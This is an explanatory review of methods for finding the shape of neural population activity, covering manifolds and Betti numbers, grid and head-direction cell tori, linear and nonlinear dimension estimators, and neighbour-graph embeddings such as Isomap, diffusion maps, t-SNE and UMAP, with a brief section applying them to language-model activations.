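# Topological and nonlinear dimensionality-reduction tools for finding the shape of neural population activity

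## Population activity as a cloud of points

Topological and nonlinear dimensionality-reduction methods describe what a large group of neurons does as a whole. Electrodes and microscopes now record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. Researchers treat the neurons' joint activity at each moment as a single point in a space with many axes, and use these methods to look for a curve or surface of few dimensions near which the points lie. If the points form a ring, for instance, the neurons may be jointly keeping track of an angle. Dimensionality reduction replaces the many numbers that describe each moment with a few, and in a nonlinear method those few can give positions on a curved surface. Topology is the mathematical study of the properties of a shape that survive stretching, such as its number of holes. Topological methods reached neuroscience in about 2008 and, according to *Topological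 Neuroscience* (Curto and Sanderson, 2025), caught on slowly until recently.

### From a recording to a manifold

The analyst cuts the recording into short time bins and counts how many spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) each neuron fires in each bin. With N neurons and T bins, this gives an N × T matrix. Each row is one neuron's activity over time, and each column, called a population vector, lists the spike counts of all the recorded neurons in one bin. The N numbers in a population vector are the coordinates of a point in the state space, which has one axis per neuron. Each time bin becomes one point, and the whole recording becomes a point cloud. A recording of 149 neurons yields points in 149 dimensions. Nobody can picture that many dimensions, but the distance between two points is as easy to compute as in three dimensions, and most of the methods need little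 else.

The columns matter more here, but an analysis can also start from the rows. Correlating each neuron's activity over time with every other neuron's gives an N × N matrix, and topological analysis of such matrices has had some success in studies of place cells and smell.

The cloud usually fills much less of the space than it would if the neurons fired independently, and tuning curves explain why. A tuning curve gives a neuron's average firing rate for each value of some quantity. Suppose three neurons have bump-shaped tuning curves for the direction an animal faces, with preferred directions 120 degrees apart. Each heading then fixes all three firing rates. When the animal faces the first neuron's preferred direction, that neuron fires at its peak and the other two are nearly silent. All three never peak at once. As the animal turns through a full circle, the population vector traces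 a closed curve.

De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, write the general case as y(t) = F(x(t)) + ξ(t). Here y(t) is the population vector, ξ(t) is noise, and x(t) is the latent variable, an unobserved quantity that determines the noise-free activity. F collects the tuning curves of all the neurons. If x has D components and F is continuous and never sends two values of x to the same point, then without noise the points lie on a D-dimensional manifold, meaning a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue. The last condition fails when x is the angle of a bar measured over a full turn. Neurons in visual cortex that respond to the bar's tilt respond identically after it turns through 180 degrees, so the population vector goes round its ring twice for each full turn.

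The latent variable may be something the experimenter did not measure, such as a motor plan, a level of arousal, or the animal's own (possibly mistaken) estimate of its heading. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, distinguish two origins for a manifold. The circuit's own dynamics may restrict the states it can pass through, or the manifold may get its shape from the variable that the neurons encode. The two coincide in continuous attractor networks, circuits whose internal connections hold the activity to a continuous family of patterns.

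### Intrinsic and linear dimension

A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. A ring has intrinsic dimension one, since a single angle is enough. A manifold's linear dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain it. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, call this the embedding dimension. A flat ring has linear dimension two. A bent ring may have linear dimension three, or even thirty, but its intrinsic dimension is still one.

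Analysts measure linear dimension with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight axis along which the points vary most, then the next, and so on. The linear dimension is the number of axes needed to account for a fixed share of the variance, commonly 80 or 95 percent.

The number of principal axes needed to capture most of the variance can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. De and Chaudhuri calculate this number for neurons whose tuning curves are identical bumps, evenly spaced around a circular variable. The covariance of two such neurons depends only on the distance between their preferred values, so each row of the N × N covariance matrix is a shifted copy of the row above it. The eigenvalues of such a matrix, which are the variances along the principal axes, are the Fourier transform of one row. For a Gaussian bump of width σ, measured as a fraction of the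 full circle, the p-th eigenvalue is proportional to exp(−4π²σ²p²). Narrower bumps therefore spread the variance over more axes, and capturing 95 percent of it takes roughly 0.44/σ axes. This is four or five axes when the width is a tenth of the circle and about 44 when it is a hundredth, although the intrinsic dimension is one in both cases.

The gap grows exponentially with the number of latent variables. With D latent variables, the eigenvalues sit on a D-dimensional lattice, and the number of lattice points that the analyst must include grows like the volume of a D-dimensional ball. For a population with broad Gaussian tuning to eight variables, the linear dimension at 95 percent exceeds 600,000. No recording has that many neurons, so the number of neurons would set the limit, and almost every PCA axis would appear to matter. These results assume idealised, noise-free tuning curves, but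 noise would only add dimensions. De and Chaudhuri expect the overestimate to be modest for head-direction cells, whose tuning is broad and whose latent variable is a single angle. It should be much worse for neurons in the rodent hippocampus that respond to under one percent of a large environment.

A high linear dimension can be useful. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimension reflects what a population encodes and that linear dimension reflects how the brain processes it. Spreading a manifold over many axes makes it easier for a downstream circuit to extract one variable with a weighted sum, without interference from the others, but too much spreading harms generalisation to new situations. The proposal is plausible, but as they concede, there is little direct evidence that the brain reads out its variables through separate weighted sums.

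### Topology and geometry

Two manifolds of the same intrinsic dimension can still differ in their geometry, which covers distances, angles and curvature, or in their topology, which covers only the properties that stay the same under continuous stretching and shrinking, without tearing or gluing. For example, a flat ring and a twisted elastic band have different geometry but the same topology.

The usual topological summary of a shape is a list of Betti numbers, which count its connected pieces (b₀), loops (b₁) and enclosed cavities (b₂). Higher Betti numbers count higher-dimensional holes.

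| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | A latent variable that would trace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A remembered vibration frequency |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | One angle, such as heading |
| Sphere (surface only) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A direction in three-dimensional space |
| Torus (surface of a doughnut) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Two independent angles |
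| 3-torus | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Three independent angles |

The torus has two independent loops, one around the tube and one around the central hole, and neither can slide along the surface to become the other. Its cavity is the hollow inside the tube. A 3-torus has one independent loop for each angle and one cavity for each pair of angles.

Betti numbers are a weak description of a shape. Curto and Sanderson point out that they are the same for a ring and a cylinder, because a cylinder can shrink to a ring without opening or closing any holes. So a cloud with one loop could come from neurons that encode heading alone, or from neurons that encode heading together with a second, non-circular quantity such as arousal. Only the intrinsic dimension distinguishes the two cases. Even knowing the dimension may not be enough to identify the shape. A sphere with two loops of wire soldered to it has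 the Betti numbers 1, 2, 1, the same as a torus. Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024), in *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, set out the conditions under which Betti numbers do identify a surface: it must be two-dimensional around every point, have no edge and no singular points (which rules out the wires), and be orientable, meaning that it has two distinct sides. They checked each condition on their simulated data before calling the result a torus, but few recordings would support such a complete check.

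Geometry captures information that counting holes misses. In *Hexagons all the way down*, Schøyen, Beshkov and colleagues (2025) compute a metric tensor for simulated neurons. This is a small matrix at each position of the animal that records how far the population vector moves for a small step in each direction. Two arrangements of neurons both produced tori, but with different geometry. In one, the steps had equal effect everywhere. In the other, many neurons preferred nearly the same position, and the surface stretched around that position and shrank elsewhere.

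### Three kinds of spatial neuron

Many of the standard test cases come from rodent neurons that track where the animal is and which way it faces. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* (Jeffery, 2024) describes the three main kinds.

Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when the animal enters a particular part of its surroundings, called a firing field. In a small laboratory enclosure, each cell has one or two firing fields. The fields of many place cells overlap and cover the floor, so their manifold is in effect a copy of the floor. It is a sheet with no holes if the box is open, or with one hole if a pillar stands in the middle.

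Each head-direction cell fires when the animal faces that cell's preferred direction, regardless of where the animal is. In a new environment the preferred directions may rotate, but they almost always rotate together. The latent variable is one angle, so the expected manifold is a ring.

Neuroscientists discovered grid cells in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, an area that sends input to the hippocampus. Each grid cell has many firing fields, evenly spaced in a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Grid cells come in modules, and Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, put the number of modules at four to ten per animal. Cells within a module share the same spacing and orientation, and their patterns differ only by a shift.

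The population activity of a grid module forms a torus because all its cells' firing patterns repeat with the same spacing and orientation. Four neighbouring firing fields of one cell mark the corners of a rhombus. If the animal moves parallel to one side by exactly that side's length, every cell in the module fires as it did before, so the population vector is the same. The left edge of the rhombus therefore produces the same population vectors as the right edge, and the bottom edge the same as the top. In the state space, each pair of opposite edges is a single set of points. Joining the left and right edges turns the rhombus into a tube, and joining the tube's two ends, which are the old top and bottom edges, makes a torus. A rat that walks one grid spacing along either axis of the pattern goes once around one of the torus's two loops.

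A hexagonal tile gives the same surface. Curto and Sanderson label its sides a, b, c, a, b, c in order. Joining the two a sides makes a cylinder with a b side and a c side at each end. Twisting the cylinder lines up b with b and c with c, so the ends can be joined. The result is often called a twisted torus, because its two axes meet at 60 degrees. The twist changes the geometry but not the topology, so the Betti numbers remain 1, 2, 1.

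The argument predicts a torus for one module at a time, because a walk that returns one module to its starting population vector will generally not do the same for a module with a different spacing. It also assumes that the animal visits the whole tile. In simulations by Kang and colleagues, the analysis failed once the grid spacing exceeded the size of the enclosure. The analysis also needs enough cells. Schøyen and colleagues prove that three grid cells can suffice to give each position in the tile its own population vector, but hole-counting methods did not recover a torus from so few. Those methods needed about 20 cells with random shifts, or six with well-chosen ones. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues found the torus in rats using between 66 and 189 grid cells per module (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, 2022).

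Some cells combine two of these kinds of tuning, firing only at grid positions and only when the animal faces a certain way. Their latent variable is three angles, two for position in the tile and one for heading, so their joint activity should trace a 3-torus. In simulated cells, Kang and colleagues found the one piece, three loops and three cavities that a 3-torus has. In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024) found three loops in 75 such cells from a rat, one matching head direction and the other two matching the grid axes. They did not count the cavities, which would have taken more computation and more neurons, so the evidence for a 3-torus in the rat is limited to the loops and what they encode.

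### The same matrix from an artificial network

The same construction works for a layer of an artificial neural network. Each unit in the layer has a numerical value, its activation, for each input, so the rows of the matrix can be units instead of neurons and the columns can be inputs instead of time bins. Each column is then the population vector for one input. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, treat the biological and artificial cases together because manifold-like structure arises in both when the units vary with the stimulus or through internal feedback.

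With language models, researchers must also decide what counts as a point. These models process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a vector for every token. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) describes three ways to turn these vectors into points: average them over each text, keep only the last token's vector, or treat every token's vector as a separate point. For 32 texts of 1,024 tokens in a layer of 4,096 units, either of the first two methods gives 32 points and the third gives 32,768, all in 4,096 dimensions. The resulting clouds may well have different shapes, so a claim about the manifold of a layer means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

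Estimates of intrinsic dimension also face an objection in principle. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) observes that a language model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible inputs can be listed one by one, and so can the activations they produce. Such a set has dimension zero under the standard mathematical definitions, however the points are arranged. This result does not carry over to models that take images. Strictly speaking, then, a language model's activations do not fill out a smooth surface, and an estimate of their intrinsic dimension describes how the points are spaced at the scales the analyst examines. Such estimates can still be informative. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) found that they rise and then fall through the layers of four language models, and do so earlier for function words such as prepositions than for nouns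 and verbs. Geometric features alone were enough to recover a token's part of speech.

### The analyst's questions

For either kind of network, an analyst must first determine how many dimensions a new point cloud has, because this limits its possible shapes and how far the data can be compressed without distorting them. The second step is to find the shape, including whether it has loops or cavities and how many. A shape is of limited use without coordinates, so the third step is to assign each population vector a position on the manifold, which the analyst can then compare with heading, location or other recorded variables. The analyst can then use the coordinates to study dynamics, meaning how the state moves along the manifold over time and whether it returns after a disturbance.

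Any of these results may be an artifact, since noise, a small sample or the method itself can produce a convincing ring. Bayones and colleagues would reserve the word "manifold" for structure that recurs across sessions, animals or separate parts of the data, has a curved or topological form that straight axes miss, and has been shown to constrain what the population does. They call anything less a subspace, though much of the literature uses "manifold" more loosely.

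## Preparing the data and estimating its dimension

Methods for finding a manifold use the distances or covariances between population vectors, and how an analyst prepares the recording changes both. The same recording can therefore give different dimensions, and even different shapes, depending on the preparation.

### From spikes to points

Bin width determines how noisy each point is. A neuron that fires at 10 spikes per second produces on average 0.1 spikes in a 10-millisecond bin, so nearly every entry in the population vector is zero or one, and the distance between two vectors depends mostly on chance. A 500-millisecond bin contains five spikes on average, and this count varies less relative to its mean. But an animal turning its head at 180 degrees per second covers a quarter of the circle in that time, and averaging over those headings moves the point inside the ring.

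Some measurements change little over a range of bin widths. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, got generally consistent linear dimensions for mouse visual cortex with bins of 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds. Shape may be more sensitive to timing. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025), randomly shifting each spike by about 100 milliseconds did little harm to the torus, but shifts of roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds destroyed it, even though each cell's hexagonal firing pattern on the floor barely changed. This jitter differs from a wide bin because it moves every neuron's spikes independently, but the result shows that single-cell maps can look normal after the joint structure is gone.

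Most analysts also smooth the spike trains, replacing each spike with a small Gaussian bump in time. This fills the gaps between spikes and blurs fast movement, as a wide bin does. It also makes consecutive bins resemble each other, so a point's nearest neighbours are often just the moments before and after it. A method that uses only near neighbours may then estimate the dimension of the trajectory itself, which is one, instead of the dimension of the surface it covers. Keeping only every tenth or twentieth bin reduces the problem.

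Standardising stops a few highly active neurons from dominating the distances. The usual method, z-scoring, subtracts each neuron's mean rate and divides by its standard deviation. This gives a nearly silent neuron, whose variation may be all noise, the same weight as a well-tuned one. Milder methods divide by the neuron's range plus a constant, or take the square root of the rates. Researchers have no agreed procedure. For recordings from the same rats, Gardner and colleagues smoothed over 50 milliseconds and z-scored, while Hermansen and colleagues smoothed over 60 milliseconds and took square roots.

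Dropping quiet periods can change the topology of the data. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, trained artificial recurrent networks on simple tasks, including reporting a stimulus's direction as soon as it appeared. In that task, activity began at silence and moved out to a ring of states, one for each direction, so the whole point cloud was roughly a cone with silence at its tip. A cone has no hole, because any loop around it can slide to the tip and shrink to a point. Discarding the low-activity moments removes the tip and leaves a cloud with a loop. Both descriptions are correct, the cone for the whole trial and the loop for the response period, but a reader needs to know which moments the analysis included. Di Sarra and colleagues warn that smoothing, PCA and keeping only the most active moments may all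 affect the topology an analysis finds.

The choice of distance raises a similar issue. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two population vectors. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores their lengths. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) are 3.7 apart in Euclidean distance and zero apart in cosine distance. Cosine distance is useful if the whole population fires more when the animal is aroused and the analyst wants to ignore that. But it would also flatten the cone above into a ring, and it is unreliable when the population is nearly silent, because one extra spike can change the angle a lot. The order of the steps matters too, because after z-scoring the angle is measured from the average state instead of from silence.

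Finally, many analysts use PCA to remove noise by projecting the data onto the leading axes and working with the projected points. This works if the noise is spread thinly over many axes and the manifold lies along the few with the most variance. But one neuron's large private noise can dominate a leading axis, and a low-variance axis can carry essential information. For example, if each neuron's tuning curve has two bumps of nearly equal height at opposite headings, the two leading axes trace the ring twice per turn, and a plot of them puts north on top of south. The axes that would separate north from south are among those removed as noise.

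### The participation ratio

The number of axes needed for a fixed share of the variance depends on an arbitrary threshold. The participation ratio avoids the threshold. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, then

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The participation ratio (PR) is 1 when one axis carries all the variance and N when N axes share it equally. Axes with very little variance hardly affect the PR.

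The participation ratio of a ring can be far larger than its intrinsic dimension, which is one. Suppose many neurons have preferred headings spread evenly round the circle, each with a Gaussian tuning curve of width 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The principal axes come in pairs, a cosine and a sine for each whole number k of cycles round the circle. The variance along each axis is proportional to exp(−0.04k²), from De and Chaudhuri's formula with the width in radians. PCA subtracts the mean, which removes k = 0. Over all nonzero integers k, positive and negative, these values sum to 7.86 and their squares to 5.27, so the participation ratio is 7.86²/5.27, or about 11.7. The first 12 axes hold about 93 percent of the variance, and reaching 95 percent takes 14.

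With pure cosine tuning, only k = 1 and k = −1 remain. Their eigenvalues are equal, so PR is (1 + 1)²/(1 + 1) = 2, and the ring lies in a plane. Gaussian bumps half a radian wide give a PR of 4.3, and bumps a tenth of a radian wide give 24. If there are two independent angles and each neuron's rate is the product of two 0.2-radian bumps, the same sum gives a PR of about 157, even though the surface has an intrinsic dimension of two.

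De and Chaudhuri's count of 0.44/σ axes for 95 percent of the variance is one case of a general formula. Capturing a share 1 − ε of the variance takes about erf⁻¹(1 − ε)/(πσ) axes, where σ is again the width as a fraction of the circle and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function. The derivation assumes that the latent variable visits all its values evenly and that the bumps are too narrow to wrap round the circle. The eigenvalue formula still holds approximately if the preferred values are unevenly spaced or the variable is not circular. The bumps need not be Gaussian either, because by an uncertainty principle any function concentrated on a small interval has a spread-out Fourier transform, and so many substantial eigenvalues. With D latent variables, the number of axes grows exponentially with D, roughly as (K/σ)^D, where K is a constant.

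De and Chaudhuri also treat multiplicative codes, in which a neuron's rate is a product of one factor per variable, as when attention scales the response to a stimulus. If the variables are independent and the neurons cover all combinations of tuning parameters, the number of axes grows as 2^(DH), where H is the entropy in bits of one factor's eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to one. This holds for broad sigmoid factors too, so the growth does not require narrow tuning.

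PCA has nevertheless worked well on many recordings, and De and Chaudhuri suggest two possible reasons. A simple task varies only a few quantities, which may limit the linear dimension however neurons encode them. Some areas, perhaps including motor cortex, may also keep their activity close to a flat subspace. Experimenters could test the first explanation by adding task variables. If it is right, the linear dimension should rise steeply.

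### Too few neurons, too few samples

A small recording pulls the participation ratio down. According to Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, the measured value roughly obeys

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true),

where P is the number of stimuli and Q the number of neurons. The rule assumes that all three numbers are large and that the rows and columns of the data matrix have mean zero and similar lengths. A true value of 50, sampled with 200 stimuli and 100 neurons, comes out at about 29.

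The bias arises because the numerator and denominator of PR are averages over products of matrix entries, and in a small sample too many of those products use the same stimulus or the same neuron twice. Chun and colleagues leave those products out. When each stimulus is presented twice, they also correct for noise by multiplying entries from one presentation with entries from the other, so that independent noise averages to zero. In simulations with a true dimension of 50, their estimate stayed close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes. It was also the steadiest of the estimators they compared on recordings from mice, monkeys and humans. They also applied it to Llama 3, a language model, using the last-token vectors of up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low in every layer, but it still rose towards the middle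 layers and then fell.

Dahmen and colleagues rewrite the participation ratio for N neurons as

PR = N / [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)].

Here v is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, m is the average covariance between pairs of neurons, and s is the standard deviation of those covariances, all divided by the average variance. The formula shows how z-scoring can change PR. For 100 independent neurons, m and s are zero, so PR is 50 if v is 1. Z-scoring makes all the variances equal, which reduces v to zero and doubles PR to 100, although the neurons are no more independent than before.

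As N grows, PR levels off at 1/(m² + s²), so analysts can extrapolate it to unrecorded neurons. Dahmen and colleagues tested this on calcium imaging recordings of at least 10,000 neurons in mouse frontal cortex. Extrapolations from 275 of those neurons fell, on average, within one standard deviation of the directly measured value. The method assumes that unrecorded neurons covary like the recorded ones. It also needs enough time bins, because noisy covariance estimates inflate s and create a false plateau.

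### Estimators that follow a curved surface

Nonlinear estimators avoid the problem of bending by using short distances, over which a smooth manifold is nearly flat. The correlation dimension, which Grassberger and Procaccia introduced in 1983, is based on the fraction of point pairs closer together than a radius r. On a D-dimensional manifold this fraction grows as r^D for small r, so doubling the radius doubles the fraction on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. The slope of the fraction against r on logarithmic axes therefore estimates D.

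Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the dimension D from ratios of the distances between a point and its neighbours. If the density of points is uniform out to the K-th neighbour, the logarithm of the K-th neighbour's distance divided by a closer neighbour's distance averages 1/D. The Levina–Bickel maximum likelihood method estimates D from these logarithms. The two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN) needs uniform density only out to the second neighbour. The probability that the second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the first is then x^(−D). The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a curve, a quarter of the points on a surface, and about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions.

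All these methods need points that are close together, and the number of points required grows exponentially with the dimension D. A common guide for the correlation dimension is 10^(D/2) points, which is 1,000 for six dimensions and ten billion for twenty. The methods also rely on short distances, which noise distorts most. Noise scatters points in every direction, so at a fine enough scale a noisy ring looks like a blob with as many dimensions as there are neurons.

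### A test on simulated recordings

In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021) measured these failures on data of known dimension. They drew d independent signals (six in most tests) from the firing rates of a monkey's motor cortex, mixed them with random weights into 96 channels, and scaled each channel to run from zero to one. To make the data curved, they applied an exponential function to every channel.

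Every method that Altan and colleagues compared found six dimensions in data without noise or curvature. On strongly curved data, the linear methods overestimated the dimension, by more than 400 percent in the worst case, while Levina–Bickel and TwoNN stayed accurate. These two also worked when the channels were rescaled by random factors of up to ten. Parallel analysis was the best of the linear methods and stayed accurate under mild curvature. It shuffles each channel separately in time, which destroys the correlations between channels, and then counts the eigenvalues of the real data that exceed the 95th percentile of those from the shuffled data.

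Noise made the estimates much less accurate. Altan and colleagues added Gaussian noise with 1, 10 and 20 percent of the signal's power (signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 10 and 7 decibels). With only 1 percent noise, Levina–Bickel and TwoNN overestimated the dimension of the curved data by about 200 percent, giving roughly 18 instead of six. Real data can easily be noisier than the 20 percent case. A neuron that averages one spike per bin, with the usual Poisson variability, has a noise variance of one, which is often more than the variance due to its tuning.

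They address this by removing noise before estimating the dimension. For flat data, PCA restored accurate estimates even at the highest noise level. For curved data, they built a joint autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that each compress half of the channels to a few numbers and reconstruct that half from them. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any difference between the two sets of compressed numbers, so the networks keep signal shared by both halves and discard noise confined to one channel. This improved the estimates considerably, but with 20 percent noise they were still about twice the true value.

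Altan and colleagues recommend using parallel analysis to find an upper bound on the dimension, then denoising the data with both PCA and the joint autoencoder. If the autoencoder reconstructs more of the variance than PCA does, the manifold is probably curved and a nonlinear estimator is appropriate. On three real motor-cortex recordings, the autoencoder reconstructed 59 to 62 percent of the variance, compared with 51 to 56 percent for PCA, which Altan and colleagues interpreted as modest curvature.

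The procedure also needs enough data and a low true dimension. On curved data with d = 6, the nonlinear methods needed more than 50 channels. Levina–Bickel needed about 600 time bins, or 30 seconds, and TwoNN more than twice that. As the true dimension rose, their estimates levelled off at about 13. An estimate of 10 from either method may therefore reflect a true dimension of 10 or 40.

### When the dimension is not small

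Fadanni and colleagues designed an estimator for data that are both curved and high-dimensional. It builds on the full correlation integral, a method that centres the points, scales each to length one, and fits the number of pairs within distance r across all values of r, not just small ones. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are nearly all the same distance apart, so the count rises more steeply with r in higher dimensions, and a few dozen points can be enough to detect a dimension of 200. Curvature makes this method inaccurate, and it gives 2.73 for a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet. The new estimator therefore applies it to neighbourhoods of many sizes, discards those that look curved or fit badly, and takes the most common estimate, which is 2.04 for the rolled sheet.

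The network with the cone-shaped cloud should have two dimensions, time and direction. The researchers' new method gave 2.35 and Levina–Bickel gave 3.34. Parallel analysis gave seven because the cone bends through many axes, and TwoNN also gave seven because of small-scale noise. After the researchers thinned out the points so that neighbours lay further apart than the noise, TwoNN gave 2.05. On Altan and colleagues' curved data, the new method's estimates followed the true dimension up to about 20, but it gave only 17 when the true dimension was 40.

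Fadanni and colleagues then reanalysed a recording by Stringer and colleagues of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse that saw 2,800 natural images, each twice. Stringer and colleagues had reported a very high dimension, but they used only linear methods, which could not rule out a sharply bent surface of few dimensions. Fadanni and colleagues first kept only the axes along which responses to the two showings agreed. Their estimator then gave dimensions of 189 and 215 for two recordings from one mouse, with ranges of about 110 to 245. The participation ratio was about 140. They found no detectable curvature and summarise the responses as a roughly linear manifold of about 150 dimensions. TwoNN gave about 55 for one recording and 30 for the other, which they attribute to its known failure in high dimensions.

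There is good evidence against a manifold of few dimensions, though it comes from a single animal. The evidence that the manifold is flat is weaker. If 2,800 points fill a 150-dimensional ball evenly, even the point nearest the centre typically lies about 95 percent of the way to the edge. Every neighbourhood in such a cloud is large, so the curvature test could detect only bends about as large as the cloud itself. The estimates for simpler stimuli are also hard to interpret. For stripes moving in 32 directions, the estimator gave about 12 dimensions, where one might expect a one-dimensional ring. However, directions 11 degrees apart may be too widely spaced to reveal a ring that bends sharply.

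Methods that assume few dimensions are poorly suited to data like the mouse responses. A two- or three-dimensional picture would have to discard or distort most of their structure, and 2,800 points are far too few to reveal holes in a 150-dimensional shape. For the trained networks, whose tasks involved only a few angles and delays, the estimated dimension was mostly between two and four. Searching for rings and tori is much more promising in data like that, or in cells that track heading or position. When TwoNN gives a low estimate and the participation ratio a high one, the points may lie on a curved surface of few dimensions, or they may form a high-dimensional cloud whose dimension TwoNN cannot measure.

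## Recovering latent variables from neighbour graphs

Estimating the dimension of a point cloud gives the number of coordinates each point needs, but not their values. Many methods for finding the values begin with a neighbour graph, which links each population vector to the few others most like it. Like the nonlinear dimension estimators, these methods rely on short distances, because long ones can be misleading. The straight-line distance between two points on opposite sides of a sharply bent ring may be small, although the animal has to turn through half a circle to get from one to the other.

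### Building the graph

The analyst computes the distance between every pair of points and lists each point's k nearest neighbours. Being a nearest neighbour is not always mutual, because an outlying point's nearest neighbour may have many closer neighbours. Most analysts therefore link two points if either is on the other's list. The links form a matrix A, with Aᵢⱼ = 1 if points i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. Row i sums to the degree dᵢ, the number of links to point i.

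The example for the methods below is 100 points spaced evenly around a circle, with each point linked to the ten nearest on either side. If adjacent points are one unit apart, opposite points are 50 units apart along the ring but only about 32 in a straight line.

### Isomap

Isomap, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford published in 2000, replaces straight-line distances with distances through the graph. The length of each link is the distance between its two points, and the new distance between any two points is the length of the shortest path between them. In the example, the shortest path between opposite points uses five links of about ten steps each, for a total of 49.

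Isomap then uses multidimensional scaling to find positions in a few dimensions that reproduce these path lengths. This method squares the distances, subtracts the row and column averages, and multiplies by −½. The coordinates are the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the ring, the first two coordinates are the cosine and sine of a point's position, so the points fall on a circle and their angle gives the heading, although the zero point and the direction in which the angle increases are arbitrary.

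No arrangement of points in flat space can exactly reproduce distances measured around a ring. Even without noise, Isomap therefore produces another pair of axes with a ninth as much variance as the first pair. A ripple in the third dimension of an Isomap plot is thus not evidence of a second latent variable.

### Laplacian eigenmaps and diffusion maps

Laplacian eigenmaps choose coordinates that differ as little as possible between linked points. For a single coordinate y, they minimise ΣAᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ)², with constraints that rule out giving every point the same value. Up to a rescaling by degree, the solutions are eigenvectors of the normalised graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. The analyst keeps the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues above zero. For the ring, these are again a cosine and a sine. The analyst has to decide how many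 eigenvectors to keep, and all of them get equal weight.

Diffusion maps start from a walker that moves along a randomly chosen link at each step. The matrix of its step probabilities is P = D⁻¹A, so that Pᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ/dᵢ. Row i of the power Pᵗ lists the probabilities of finding the walker at each point, t steps after it leaves point i. In Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, the diffusion distance between points i and j is given by

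dₜ(i, j)² = V Σₖ [(Pᵗ)ᵢₖ − (Pᵗ)ⱼₖ]² / dₖ,

where V is the sum of all the degrees. Two points are close if walkers that leave them tend to end up in the same places.

Apart from the constant V, the same distance is an ordinary Euclidean distance between coordinates built from the eigenvectors of L. Each coordinate is an eigenvector divided by the square root of the degree and multiplied by (1 − μ)ᵗ, where μ is its eigenvalue. Patterns that vary quickly across the graph therefore fade as t grows. After eight steps on the example ring, the pattern with one cycle keeps 54 percent of its size, the pattern with two cycles keeps 7 percent, and the pattern with three keeps 0.1 percent. The analyst sets the scale of interest by choosing t and does not need to fix the number of axes.

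### t-SNE and UMAP

Two newer methods, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) and uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP), produce most two- and three-dimensional pictures of neural data. Both give each pair of neighbours in the data a weight, then move points on a map until the map's weights match those from the data.

In t-SNE, the weight from point i to point j is proportional to exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²), where dᵢⱼ is their distance in the state space. The method adjusts σᵢ for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours (the perplexity, often 30), then averages the weights from i to j and from j to i. On the map, the weight is proportional to 1/(1 + distance²). t-SNE arranges the map to minimise the mismatch Σ p log(p/q), where p are the weights in the data and q are those on the map. This penalises separating true neighbours much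 more heavily than placing distant points close together.

UMAP weights the link from point i to point j by exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ), where ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always has a weight of one. Its loss function has a second term that pushes unlinked points apart, and UMAP estimates this term from randomly sampled pairs.

The choice of settings matters and depends on the size of the data. For recordings from medial frontal cortex, *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* used cosine distance, three output dimensions and 50 neighbours, in line with earlier work. The cloud had only 360 points, so each point's neighbours made up about a seventh of the data. A neighbourhood of that size favours the overall arrangement over fine detail.

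### Reading heading from a spline

When the data form a ring, SPUD (spline parameterisation for unsupervised decoding), a method from 2019, assigns an angle to each moment by fitting a curve through the cloud of data points. The analyst first finds the number of loops with persistent homology, which counts holes at every distance scale, and estimates the intrinsic dimension. The analyst then fits a spline, a curve or surface made of simple pieces, with the same shape and dimension.

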